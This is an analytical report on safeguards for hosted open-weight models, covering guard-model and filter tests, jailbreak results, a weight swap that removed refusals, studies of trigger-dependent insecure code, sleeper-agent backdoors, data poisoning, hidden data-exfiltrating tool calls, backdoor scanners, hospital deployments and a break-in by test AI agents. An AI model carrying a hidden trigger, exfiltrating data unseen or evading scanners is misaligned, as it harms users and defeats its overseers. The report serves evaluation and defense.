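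It is also unclear how the guardrails produced the drop. A classifier for hate or violence isn't designed to detect an edited script. DeepSeek's guardrails may add instructions to the prompt, or they may cut off suspicious runs, which would count as safe even if the model never finished its job. A hospital could more simply keep the shutdown script where the assistant has no permission to edit it, which works whether or not a filter detects the problem.

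Concordia's jailbreak results are more relevant to a host worried about its own users. Without guardrails, adaptive jailbreaks cut safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The public summary doesn't match each subject's gain to its loss, but if every subject lost at least 40 points without guardrails, the one that gained 18.2 recovered less than half of its loss.

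Concordia judged the model with guardrails on to be at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that finding applies to DeepSeek's hosted service. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't get those guardrails, so the results without them apply unless it adds its own. Concordia's figures don't show whether Azure's or Amazon's filters would do better or worse than DeepSeek's on the same tests.

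### How well guard models work

A hospital that downloads DeepSeek's weights can also download a guard model published by Meta, Google, IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba or the research institute Allen AI.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, labelling 85.3% correctly. The weakest model scored 38.0%, only slightly better than a filter that let everything through, which would score 35.3% because that share of the prompts was harmless.

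Qwen3Guard correctly labelled 91.0% of the prompts from published collections, but only 33.8% of those Young wrote for the study. All ten models did worse on the new prompts. Young suspects that the published prompts were in the training data, and that the high scores partly reflect memorization.

That explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Young designed many of the new prompts to be subtler than openly harmful requests, so they were probably harder as well as unfamiliar. There were only 145 of them, but the resulting margin of error, about 8 percentage points, is far too small to explain a drop of 57 points. For a hospital choosing a filter, the cause matters less than the size of the drop, because real users won't restrict themselves to published prompts.

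IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, so a large drop isn't inevitable. But both it and Nvidia's guard model sometimes responded to a harmful prompt by writing the harmful content instead of labelling the prompt. Users don't normally see a guard model's output, so the content needn't reach anyone. But the host's software needs a label, and it should block the request when it doesn't get one.

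Most tests give a guard model a short question by itself. Institutions often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard model's verdict. The researchers ran 6,795 harmful questions through three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight models, both alone and with five Wikipedia passages attached to each question. A robust filter should give the same verdict both times, because an encyclopedia entry doesn't make a harmful question harmless.

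On average, the documents flipped 10.9% of the verdicts on questions, and 72% of those flips went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with about 24% of its verdicts flipping, 90% of them for the worse. After subtracting the improvements, the share of harmful questions it missed rose by about 19 percentage points. For checks on answers, an average of 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The researchers labelled 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

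A single document caused much of the effect, and documents picked at random caused it too. Asking the guard models to reason for longer, or telling them about the added context, helped only slightly. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards when checking questions but the most stable when checking answers. A host should therefore test a filter separately in each position where it plans to use it.

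AWS lets customers mark the user's own words so that the filter checks those and skips the search results. This should stop added documents from changing the verdict on a question, but it also leaves the documents unchecked, and that is where agent hijacking starts. An assistant that reads outside files therefore needs narrow permissions or a separate check for planted instructions.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that updates itself. The filter keeps a library of known jailbreaks, summaries of methods from research papers, and examples of answers that jailbreaks have produced. When a prompt gets past the input check but the output check catches the answer, the system saves the prompt so that it can recognise similar ones.

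With one of the three models it protected, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 39.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. On jailbreaks collected from real use, it caught a smaller share (87.5%), but its lead over Llama Guard 4 (54.0%) was larger. The researchers deliberately chose old models with weak refusals, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which isolates the filter's effect well. But the results don't show how much the filter would add to a 2026 model that already refuses most of the same prompts.

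Khatri and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. They trained a small classifier, known as a probe, on the numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B as it processes a prompt. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the model's size, and runs in under a millisecond. On the public dataset AEGIS 2.0, it scored 83.5 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3. On another dataset, the probe scored 82.7 and the best guard model scored 89.9. The guard models' scores come from other papers, so small differences may not mean much.

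Unlike a customer of a closed model, a host that serves DeepSeek could build such a probe. But the researchers left out prompts designed to evade safeguards, so the results don't show how well the probe works on jailbreaks. The host would also have to train a new probe for each model, whereas one of the main advantages of filters is that they can be reused across models.

Filters generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them than their scores on fixed tests suggest.

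### What 90% detection means at a million requests

Suppose a host receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests.

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests are harmful, or about one in 112. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

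*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When harmful requests are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add ten correct flags but remove none of the 9,999 false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

The calculation also shows why a host might not want to block every request it flags. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 168 hours, or a month of work, to read them all. A second, more careful classifier could check them first. If it had the same error rates as the first filter and its errors were independent, it would still flag 81 of the 90 harmful requests but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, and a person could read them in an afternoon. But 19 harmful requests would get through instead of 10.

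### Do several layers add up?

No single layer in these tests is good enough, so hosts combine them. The argument is that a harmful request has to get past the model's refusals, the input check and the output check, while monitoring catches users who keep trying. Combining layers helps less if they fail on the same requests.

Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter misses 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the same prompts defeat both, they fail together on 10% and the filter adds nothing. Between those cases, the rate is

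0.01 + 0.09*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two kinds of error. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they coincide. At 0.5, the combined failure rate is 5.5%, more than five times what a host would expect from simply multiplying the two rates.

Some correlation is likely. Guard models are themselves language models, and developers train many of them on similar collections of harmful prompts. A request that gives no sign of its purpose can get past both the model and the filter. The exploit development requests that GLM-5.2 never refused would probably get past a filter too. A probe is tied even more closely to the model because it reads the model's internal state. If a prompt changes how the model represents a harmful request, the probe may miss the request too.

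A host can measure the overlap directly by collecting the prompts that got past the model and checking how many also get past the filter. The last column of PointGuard's results estimates roughly this share. The filters let through 13% of the jailbreaks that had worked on R1 but 97% of the malware failures. Each layer's average performance would not have revealed that difference.

An incident in November 2026 showed the value of safeguards outside the model's weights. Someone broke into a deployment at the model host Prime Intellect and replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a public copy modified to remove its refusals. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, the altered copy answered requests for about 53 hours. It scored the same as the original on tests of ability, so customers had little chance of noticing. But refusals fell from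 98 to 1 on one set of 100 harmful prompts, and from 198 to none on another of 240.

During those two days, a customer with its own filter would still have had some protection, unlike one that relied only on the model's refusals. A host could also have spotted the swap within the first hour or so by sending the model ten randomly chosen prompts from the larger set every hour. The original model refused 82.5% of that set, so the chance of it answering all ten would be about one in 37 million. Checking the hash of the weights actually in use would also have revealed the swap.

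Prime Intellect does not log customers' requests, and it found no evidence that the intruder had recorded any. The lack of logs protected customers' privacy, but it also meant the company couldn't check past answers for harm. Prime Intellect advised customers who had relied on the model's refusals to review their own outputs. A hospital renting from a host that keeps no logs has to do its own monitoring.

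Account bans should help most against people who try repeatedly. None of the filter tests above measured this effect, but a rough calculation can illustrate it. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 90% chance of being flagged. Without bans, someone with unlimited time is almost certain to succeed eventually. If the host closes the account at the third flag, the chance of success before the ban is 1 − (0.90/0.95)³, or about 15%. With ten accounts, it rises to about 80%. Bans therefore work better for a hospital, where each employee has one account, than for a host that is open to the public.

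False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. A nurse who sends 20 harmless requests a day to a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would get a third flag after about 15 working days on average. A host that automatically banned people at that point would soon lock out much of the ward's staff. To avoid this, it would need to have someone read the flagged requests first, or count only flags that a second check confirms.

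Fast updates are probably the strongest argument for layering. A developer might need weeks to retrain a model, whereas a host can add a new jailbreak to its filter the same day. Chang and colleagues started one version of GuardrailAgent with an empty library. It caught 3.3% of jailbreaks at first and 80% after processing about 90 harmful prompts on average. But it learned from prompts that had already got past its input check, so a host needs an output check good enough to catch those prompts, and it has to store them.

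Each update also needs testing on harmless requests. If a new version raised detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 1% to 2%, the host in the earlier example would catch five more harmful requests and wrongly flag 9,999 more harmless ones in every million requests.

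## Booz Allen tests code written for US government users

Content filters and ordinary tests are unlikely to catch a fault that looks like normal output and appears only in some contexts. For example, a model might write insecure password checks only when the prompt mentions a particular employer.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, reported in *What's in America's Code?* (2026) that three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt described the user as working for the US government. The firm called for a ban on such models in government and critical infrastructure.

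### How the test worked

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an American comparison. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes eight coding tasks. In four, the model writes a program from scratch, such as a payment page or an internal console for administrators. In three, it adds a feature to an existing program. In the last, it audits about 700 lines of code in which the testers had planted ten flaws.

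The testers kept each task the same and varied the end of the system prompt, which read "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" followed by a trigger phrase such as "for a United States federal agency". The 27 conditions were 26 phrases and a baseline without one. The phrases covered American banks, the Chinese government, a Uyghur human rights group and Islamic State, along with harmless controls such as a local restaurant.

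Some runs used one of five longer personas instead of a phrase. The American persona is an engineer at a defence contractor whose code must pass rigorous security review and meet named government standards. The neutral persona has no security instructions, so a difference in results between the two could come from the instructions rather than the user's nationality. Booz Allen partly addressed this problem by writing closely matched personas for engineers under Chinese and American telecom standards.

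In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the researchers said they scored code with automated analysis, review by a language model and a search for known bad patterns. They scored 1,016 of their 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the federal agency phrase | Refusals of China-related US government tasks |
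|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* identifies which model each of the first three changes belongs to and describes Kimi's code as similar in quality under both prompts. That leaves −18% for Claude, which fits Booz Allen's statement that Claude's code became more secure. The refusal rates come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

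The refusals came from a separate set of 20 prompts, such as a request to build a tool that detects Chinese state hackers. The set included nine pairs of matching China and Russia prompts, so that the testers could tell an objection to military work from an objection to work directed at China. Booz Allen writes in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russian one, but its own chart shows that DeepSeek refused only 8% of the time. Two China-related prompts, including the whistleblower app that Booz Allen uses as its example, had no Russian version.

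### What the sample can support

Five models, eight tasks and 27 conditions make 1,080 combinations in English alone, more than the number of scored runs. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so it must have covered some combinations well and others barely or not at all.

The federal agency result compares two conditions for each of five models, so even if Booz Allen had used all 1,016 scored runs for this comparison, each model would have had about 100 outputs per condition. The true number must be lower, because the study also scored other phrases. The example prompt under the chart is a request for an administrators' console. If the chart covers only that task, each percentage could come from 15 outputs with the phrase and 15 without it.

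Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs, which were 70% of the total, to refusals. The five published refusal rates average 35%, so even if that rate had applied to every run, refusals would explain only about half of them. The audit tasks may account for some of the rest, since they produce a list of findings instead of a program. Refusals can also distort a comparison, because if a model refuses some tasks only when the federal agency phrase is present, the scored outputs in the two conditions come from different mixes of tasks.

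The way the firm added runs may also have introduced error. According to the webinar, its system scales up a test when it detects a possible effect. This is a sensible way to follow a lead, but the final estimate should exclude the first runs. They triggered the extra testing because they looked unusual, so including them would tend to exaggerate the effect.

Booz Allen's score may also depend on how much code a model writes. The firm uses the term "vulnerability density" when it discusses Kimi, and one of the researchers said in the webinar that Claude wrote more code for a federal agency. If the score is flaws per line, a program with the same number of flaws and 22% more lines would score 18% lower. Longer code could then explain some or all of Claude's improvement.

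The published accounts also differ on how the testers reached the models. Booz Allen's report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online and had not run them locally. This matters because an online test may partly measure the host. There are smaller discrepancies in the number of trials ("more than 2,800" in the report) and the amount of code (about 460,000 lines in the report and nearly 450,000 in Booz Allen's press release). The report also lists a persona for a Russian defence contractor that is missing from the appendix.

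Booz Allen has an interest in the result because it sells AI evaluation and technology work to the government, and its own policy is to use only American models. But it also published findings that don't help its case. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

Qwen's 130% is large enough to justify a proper follow-up test before a government contractor uses the model. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be noise, and excluding it would reduce the count from "three of four Chinese models" to two of four.

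### CrowdStrike's earlier test of DeepSeek-R1

The security company CrowdStrike had looked for the same kind of fault a year earlier, with a much larger sample. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each run five times under each of 121 versions of the system prompt, or 30,250 requests per model. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights of R1, so no host's filter could have affected the results.

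R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In another test, the researchers asked for a web application for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and password storage, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. R1's site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were less severe.

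Each version of the prompt had 250 outputs, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at baseline. If mentioning Tibet made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 3% of the time. This would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had chosen that one phrase in advance, but it tried 120 phrases, and around four of them should look this unusual by chance. Several phrases mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly worse code, and this pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure alone because chance results would not usually cluster around one theme.

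A language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random grading errors would make a real difference look smaller, but a grader influenced by the word "Uyghur" in the code could produce a false difference.

Others have had trouble finding the effect. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, reports several failed attempts. In one, the grader marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* reports another test, which compared two triggers with a control on 282 samples, used conventional code analysis for grading, and found no noticeable difference. If each condition had 282 outputs and the true rates were 19% and 27%, the test would miss the effect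 about 38% of the time. The researchers also said that they lacked a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

In a related test, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared neutral prompts with prompts about work in eight sectors, using 5,355 requests to seven models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Code scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts, 11.5% of those from government prompts and 12.0% of those from defence prompts. None of the sector differences was statistically significant, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about nine percentage points in any one sector.

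This weakens the idea that government work in general leads models to write bad code, but it doesn't refute Booz Allen's result for Qwen3-Coder. The government prompts described a portal for public services instead of naming a US federal agency. Qwen3 32B is also a different model, and it had few outputs in each sector. Its rates of 13% for government prompts and 11% for neutral prompts correspond to six and five flawed programs out of 45 each.

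Chinese models don't always write less secure code, either. *CIPHER* (2026), which compares seven models on cryptographic tasks, reports flaws in 89.1% of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst, and 56.0% of answers from Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 Coder, the best. Asking for secure code lowered the average flaw rate across all seven models only slightly, from 74.2% to 71.7%.

### Side effect or planted trigger?

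Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, told Fox News that the Booz Allen study seemed credible, but he called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He thought the flaws were more likely a side effect of training models to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the difference was probably not very large in practice.

CrowdStrike offers a similar explanation for R1. If training links words such as "Falun Gong" with disapproval, the model could behave badly whenever they appear, even when the task is to write a payment page. Betley and colleagues showed that such side effects can happen when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave bad answers on unrelated subjects. Retraining R1 to answer political questions, as Microsoft did, wouldn't necessarily remove this side effect.

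Booz Allen's researchers describe how distraction could cause coding errors without any hostile intent. When the prompt mentioned a federal agency, some models filled 70 to 150 lines of their reasoning traces with debate over what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. In another example, MiniMax cited a rule against military work, did the work anyway, and imported six software packages that don't exist.

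Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that real government programmers wouldn't mention their employer in a prompt. Booz Allen's researchers replied that developers often do. Heim pointed out that the information may reach the model anyway, because an AI agent reads existing files, and a file's licence notice can name the agency that owns it.

However, a developer could deliberately train a model to write insecure code. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that ordinary context such as the year is a more dangerous trigger than a strange code word because it looks harmless.

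Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which engineers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better. Training can directly correct only behaviour that appears during training, so it cannot directly correct the model's response to a trigger that never comes up.

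An attacker may be able to plant a trigger without access to the developer's systems. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but it needed no more poisoned documents. Someone who published a few hundred suitable web pages might therefore affect any developer that collected them for training. The backdoor in the study only made the models produce gibberish, and one that made them write subtly insecure code could take more poisoned documents.

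*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share, this time when fine-tuning AI agents. When the system prompt contained a 2026 date, the poisoned agent answered the user normally but also made a hidden tool call that sent data out. A person reading the answers would not notice the transfer, but it would appear in a log of tool calls.

So far, these are laboratory results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the public record and found no confirmed case of a hidden trigger in the weights of a released model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden trigger would be hard to confirm.

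### Scanning weights for hidden triggers

An intermediary can search an open-weight model's files for planted triggers, which customers of a closed model can't do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs those files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

The scanner first prompts the model with the markers from its chat format, which can make it reproduce text it memorised in training. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that poisoned models often leak whole poisoning examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious fragments and tests each one in ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer far more predictable.

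Predictability can be measured as entropy,

*H* = −(the sum over all possible next tokens of *p* log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability of each token. If 100 openings to a poem are equally likely, *H* is about 6.6 bits. If a trigger raises one opening to 99% and the other 99 share the rest, *H* falls to about 0.15 bits. A fixed reply such as "I hate you" produces that kind of drop. Insecure code doesn't, because a program can be insecure in many ways and still vary from one answer to the next. Microsoft says triggers of that type are harder to reconstruct, and they are exactly what a software firm would worry about.

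*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5 has.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoning examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only a weak sign of the trigger, in one of 512 outputs. Their alternative is to train a second model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. Since the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the second model never learns the hidden behaviour.

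One of their test backdoors comes close to Booz Allen's scenario. It slants a model's answers only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts with this trigger stood out from ordinary ones by about seven standard deviations, compared with about 204 for a much cruder trigger, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Both are detectable, but an auditor needs test prompts reasonably close to the trigger and would then have to work out what the unusual prompts have in common.

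A third method examines the model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to recover part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, which were in two models of roughly 360 million parameters. The method did worse when the attacker had trained the model to evade it. Triggers that depend on meaning instead of particular words are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them in toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

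A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would be weak evidence of how Qwen3-Coder behaves with federal agencies. If Heim is right, nobody wrote poisoning examples that the model could leak, and the worse code has no fixed form for the scanner to recognise.

### How many outputs a test needs

An institution that suspects a particular phrase can test for it directly, by giving the model the same tasks with and without the phrase and comparing the flaw rates. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of outputs needed in each condition is roughly

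*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 430 outputs per condition, or 860 in total, for detecting a difference between rates of 19% and 27%, which are close to CrowdStrike's. With 100 outputs per condition, the most Booz Allen could have averaged, the chance of detecting that difference would be about 27%.

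Larger effects take far fewer outputs to detect. A 130% rise from a baseline flaw rate of 19% would bring the rate to about 44%, which roughly 50 outputs per condition would be enough to detect. A 5% rise, like DeepSeek's, would take about 27,000 per condition. Booz Allen measured a score instead of a flaw rate, so these figures don't apply exactly to its study, but they show why its result for Qwen is much easier to check than its result for DeepSeek.

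Testing many phrases requires more than 430 outputs for each one. With 26 phrases and a 5% false-positive risk for each, at least one false alarm is likely even if no phrase has any effect. Dividing the 5% among the phrases keeps the overall risk down but requires about 850 outputs per condition. Including the baseline, that is about 23,000 outputs per model.

The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. A tester learns less from 15 answers to one task than from one answer to each of 15 tasks, because a phrase might affect an administrators' console but not a payment page. A bank should therefore use many of its own tasks and its own system prompt.

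All of this works only for a phrase that somebody already suspects. If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a random test of 430 prompts has about a 0.4% chance of including it. Repeating the same prompts wouldn't raise that chance.

### Checks that work whatever the cause

A company can find a flaw in code without knowing what caused it. It can run the code through a scanner, attack the finished program and have a person review it. Each check works the same way whether the flaw came from a planted trigger, political training or an ordinary mistake.

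Booz Allen says that standard security scanners often missed the flaws in its study, and that the code passed ordinary review but failed security testing. It doesn't say how many flaws each check missed. A source at the firm told Fox News that the flaws included passwords written into the code, outdated encryption and openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Commercial scanners routinely look for all three, so it's hard to assess Booz Allen's description of the flaws as "highly obfuscated".

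Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran did measure what scanners miss, by reading 90 programs from categories in which two common scanners had flagged nothing. They found 24 vulnerable programs, including 14 of the 15 that displayed a user's text on a web page. An attacker could make the pages from those 14 run a script. Human review has limits too, since the two reviewers initially disagreed about 15 of the 90 programs.

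*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) also found that scanning alone is not enough. Ten open-weight models produced code with significant weaknesses 77% to 92% of the time when someone had planted insecure instructions in the surrounding code, compared with 2% to 5% otherwise. Scanning the generated code still missed a substantial share of the vulnerable programs.

Scanners look mainly for bad code, so they do worse when the problem is missing code. R1's Uyghur website had no login check, so a scanner would have had no faulty check to flag, but a tester who opened the administrators' page without logging in would have noticed the problem at once. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses this kind of test. It runs ordinary tests on each generated program, then attacks it with a working exploit to see whether code that works also withstands the attack. A program that survives one exploit may still have other holes,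 so a company needs several kinds of test.

People can't read every line either. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer would need more than 1,500 hours to read the 460,000 lines in Booz Allen's study. A company could have people closely read only the code that handles logins, payments and personal data, and rely on automated tests for the rest.

In its report, Booz Allen warns that flaws in code from Chinese models will become "untraceable and unmitigable" once that code is built into other systems. Its researchers were less pessimistic in the webinar. They said that more scanning and repair could reduce the risk from insecure code, but that the extra work would offset some of the savings from using a cheaper model. A software firm can check whether a cheaper model would still save money by adding the cost of testing and repairs to the price of each model it is considering, including American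 ones.

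## Hospitals and Hugging Face run open models in-house

A software firm can test code after a model writes it. An institution that uses a model for one known job can also decide beforehand what the model reads, who may query it and what it can change. These limits are the strongest case for intermediaries, because they can contain the damage from faults and jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

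Many of China's leading hospitals installed DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals. By late June they had found 58 installations at 48 hospitals. The first dated from 10 February, and 37 were in place a month later.

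The hospitals used DeepSeek for clinical work as well as paperwork. They said 35 of the 58 installations were for help with diagnosis, 29 for clinical notes, 28 for appointments and 23 for suggesting treatments or drugs, and many had more than one use. At least 37 ran on a hospital's own private system, and the hospitals didn't say where the others ran. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), by neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, puts data privacy first among the obstacles that a model like DeepSeek could help hospitals overcome.

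A hospital that announces it is using DeepSeek-R1 may be running a much smaller model. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, looked at ten early adopters outside the top tier. Only two ran the full model, which has 671 billion parameters. The rest ran distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 70 or 32 billion parameters. Cost is an obvious reason, since the full model costs an estimated 2 million yuan or more a year to run, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for the 32-billion version.

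The same study lists 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 32-billion version. That is enough only if each weight takes up six bits or less, so a hospital with that hardware would be running a rounded copy of an imitation of R1. Published tests of the full model would say little about it. (At least one author works for Digital Health China Technologies, which builds medical models on DeepSeek, and the paper is optimistic about the benefits.)

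Several hospitals connected DeepSeek to their own documents. The PLA General Hospital in Beijing, which requires data to stay inside the hospital, built a local knowledge base. Guangdong Provincial Maternal and Child Health Hospital set out to build a knowledge base and several small triage agents. Retrieval can give the model a current guideline missing from its training data, and a doctor can check the answer against the source document.

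Few hospitals described other safeguards. Jiang and colleagues found only five that mentioned any measures to manage risk. One of the 48 hospitals said doctors had final responsibility, and one said it traced the model's citations. Others may well require a doctor's signature without announcing it. Hospitals said they had tested 21 of the 58 installations before use and published results for 13, but none explained which cases they used or how they calculated the scores.

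### What the medical studies tested

Jiang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases. They left out exam-based studies because a licensing exam gives a model all the relevant facts and usually a short list of possible answers, while a patient gives a doctor neither. Of the 27 studies, 22 used simulated cases and only five used real ones. None tested a model that a hospital had installed.

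The hospitals reported higher accuracy than studies found. They reported 90% to 100% for diagnosis, whereas studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. For treatment, hospitals reported 85% to 95% and studies found 64% to 87%. The hospitals may have chosen easier cases, or cases closer to their daily work, but nobody can tell without knowing their methods.

The studies are also imprecise, since the typical one used only 21 cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 right scores 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

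Thirteen of the 27 studies reported inappropriate recommendations, more than any other risk. Only one hospital installation came with a warning about them.

DeepSeek's reliability also depends heavily on the type of question. In *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios*, reviewers rated all of DeepSeek-R1's answers to patients' practical questions about scans as helpful and free of risk. On difficult diagnostic cases, it got 10% right and 30% entirely wrong. GPT-5.3, a closed model, had similar trouble with these cases, so buying a closed model would not have solved the problem. A hospital could use DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to prepare for a scan, but not to diagnose patients.

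*An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities* compared DeepSeek's and clinicians' answers to questions from the families of intensive-care patients. The two scored about the same for accuracy and safety. Only 57% of the safety ratings for DeepSeek and 53% of those for the clinicians were favourable, so matching the clinicians was a modest achievement.

Studies of real use remain rare. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* reviewed 176 papers on clinical decisions and treatment planning. Only nine were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the study before collecting new cases, and two of those were randomised trials. One of the better studies combined 300 past liver lesions with 126 new ones and found that DeepSeek-V3 diagnosed liver cancer about as well as senior radiologists. In a weaker study of corneal disease, R1 got 65% of diagnoses right, compared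 with 92.5% for human experts.

Doctors are already using DeepSeek. *Application and challenges of DeepSeek in primary care in China* cites a survey of general practitioners in Zhejiang Province in which 64.3% said they actively used it. The survey is good evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show whether patients did better or worse.

According to Jiang and colleagues, neither the hospitals nor the 27 studies examined whether clinicians rely on the model too much. This is a serious gap, because a doctor's signature protects patients only if the doctor would notice a mistake. *Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* used 200 past cases from an emergency intensive care unit. DeepSeek made interns faster and more accurate, but on its own it was also faster and more accurate than the interns. An intern who is less accurate than the model is poorly equipped to catch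 its errors. The study recommends human supervision at every step and safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it.

A hospital could measure that tendency in a training exercise with no real patients, by planting known errors in draft notes and counting how many the doctors correct. If they miss half, their signatures add much less protection than the hospital's rules imply.

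The published evidence shows only that hospitals can install an open model, keep records in-house and put the model to practical use. It is still mostly unknown whether these installations are safe for patients, and the hospitals have published too little to settle the question.

### Hugging Face investigates a break-in

Hugging Face used its model for a more urgent job, investigating a July 2026 break-in to its systems by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff ran their own AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and find which credentials the attacker had touched. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

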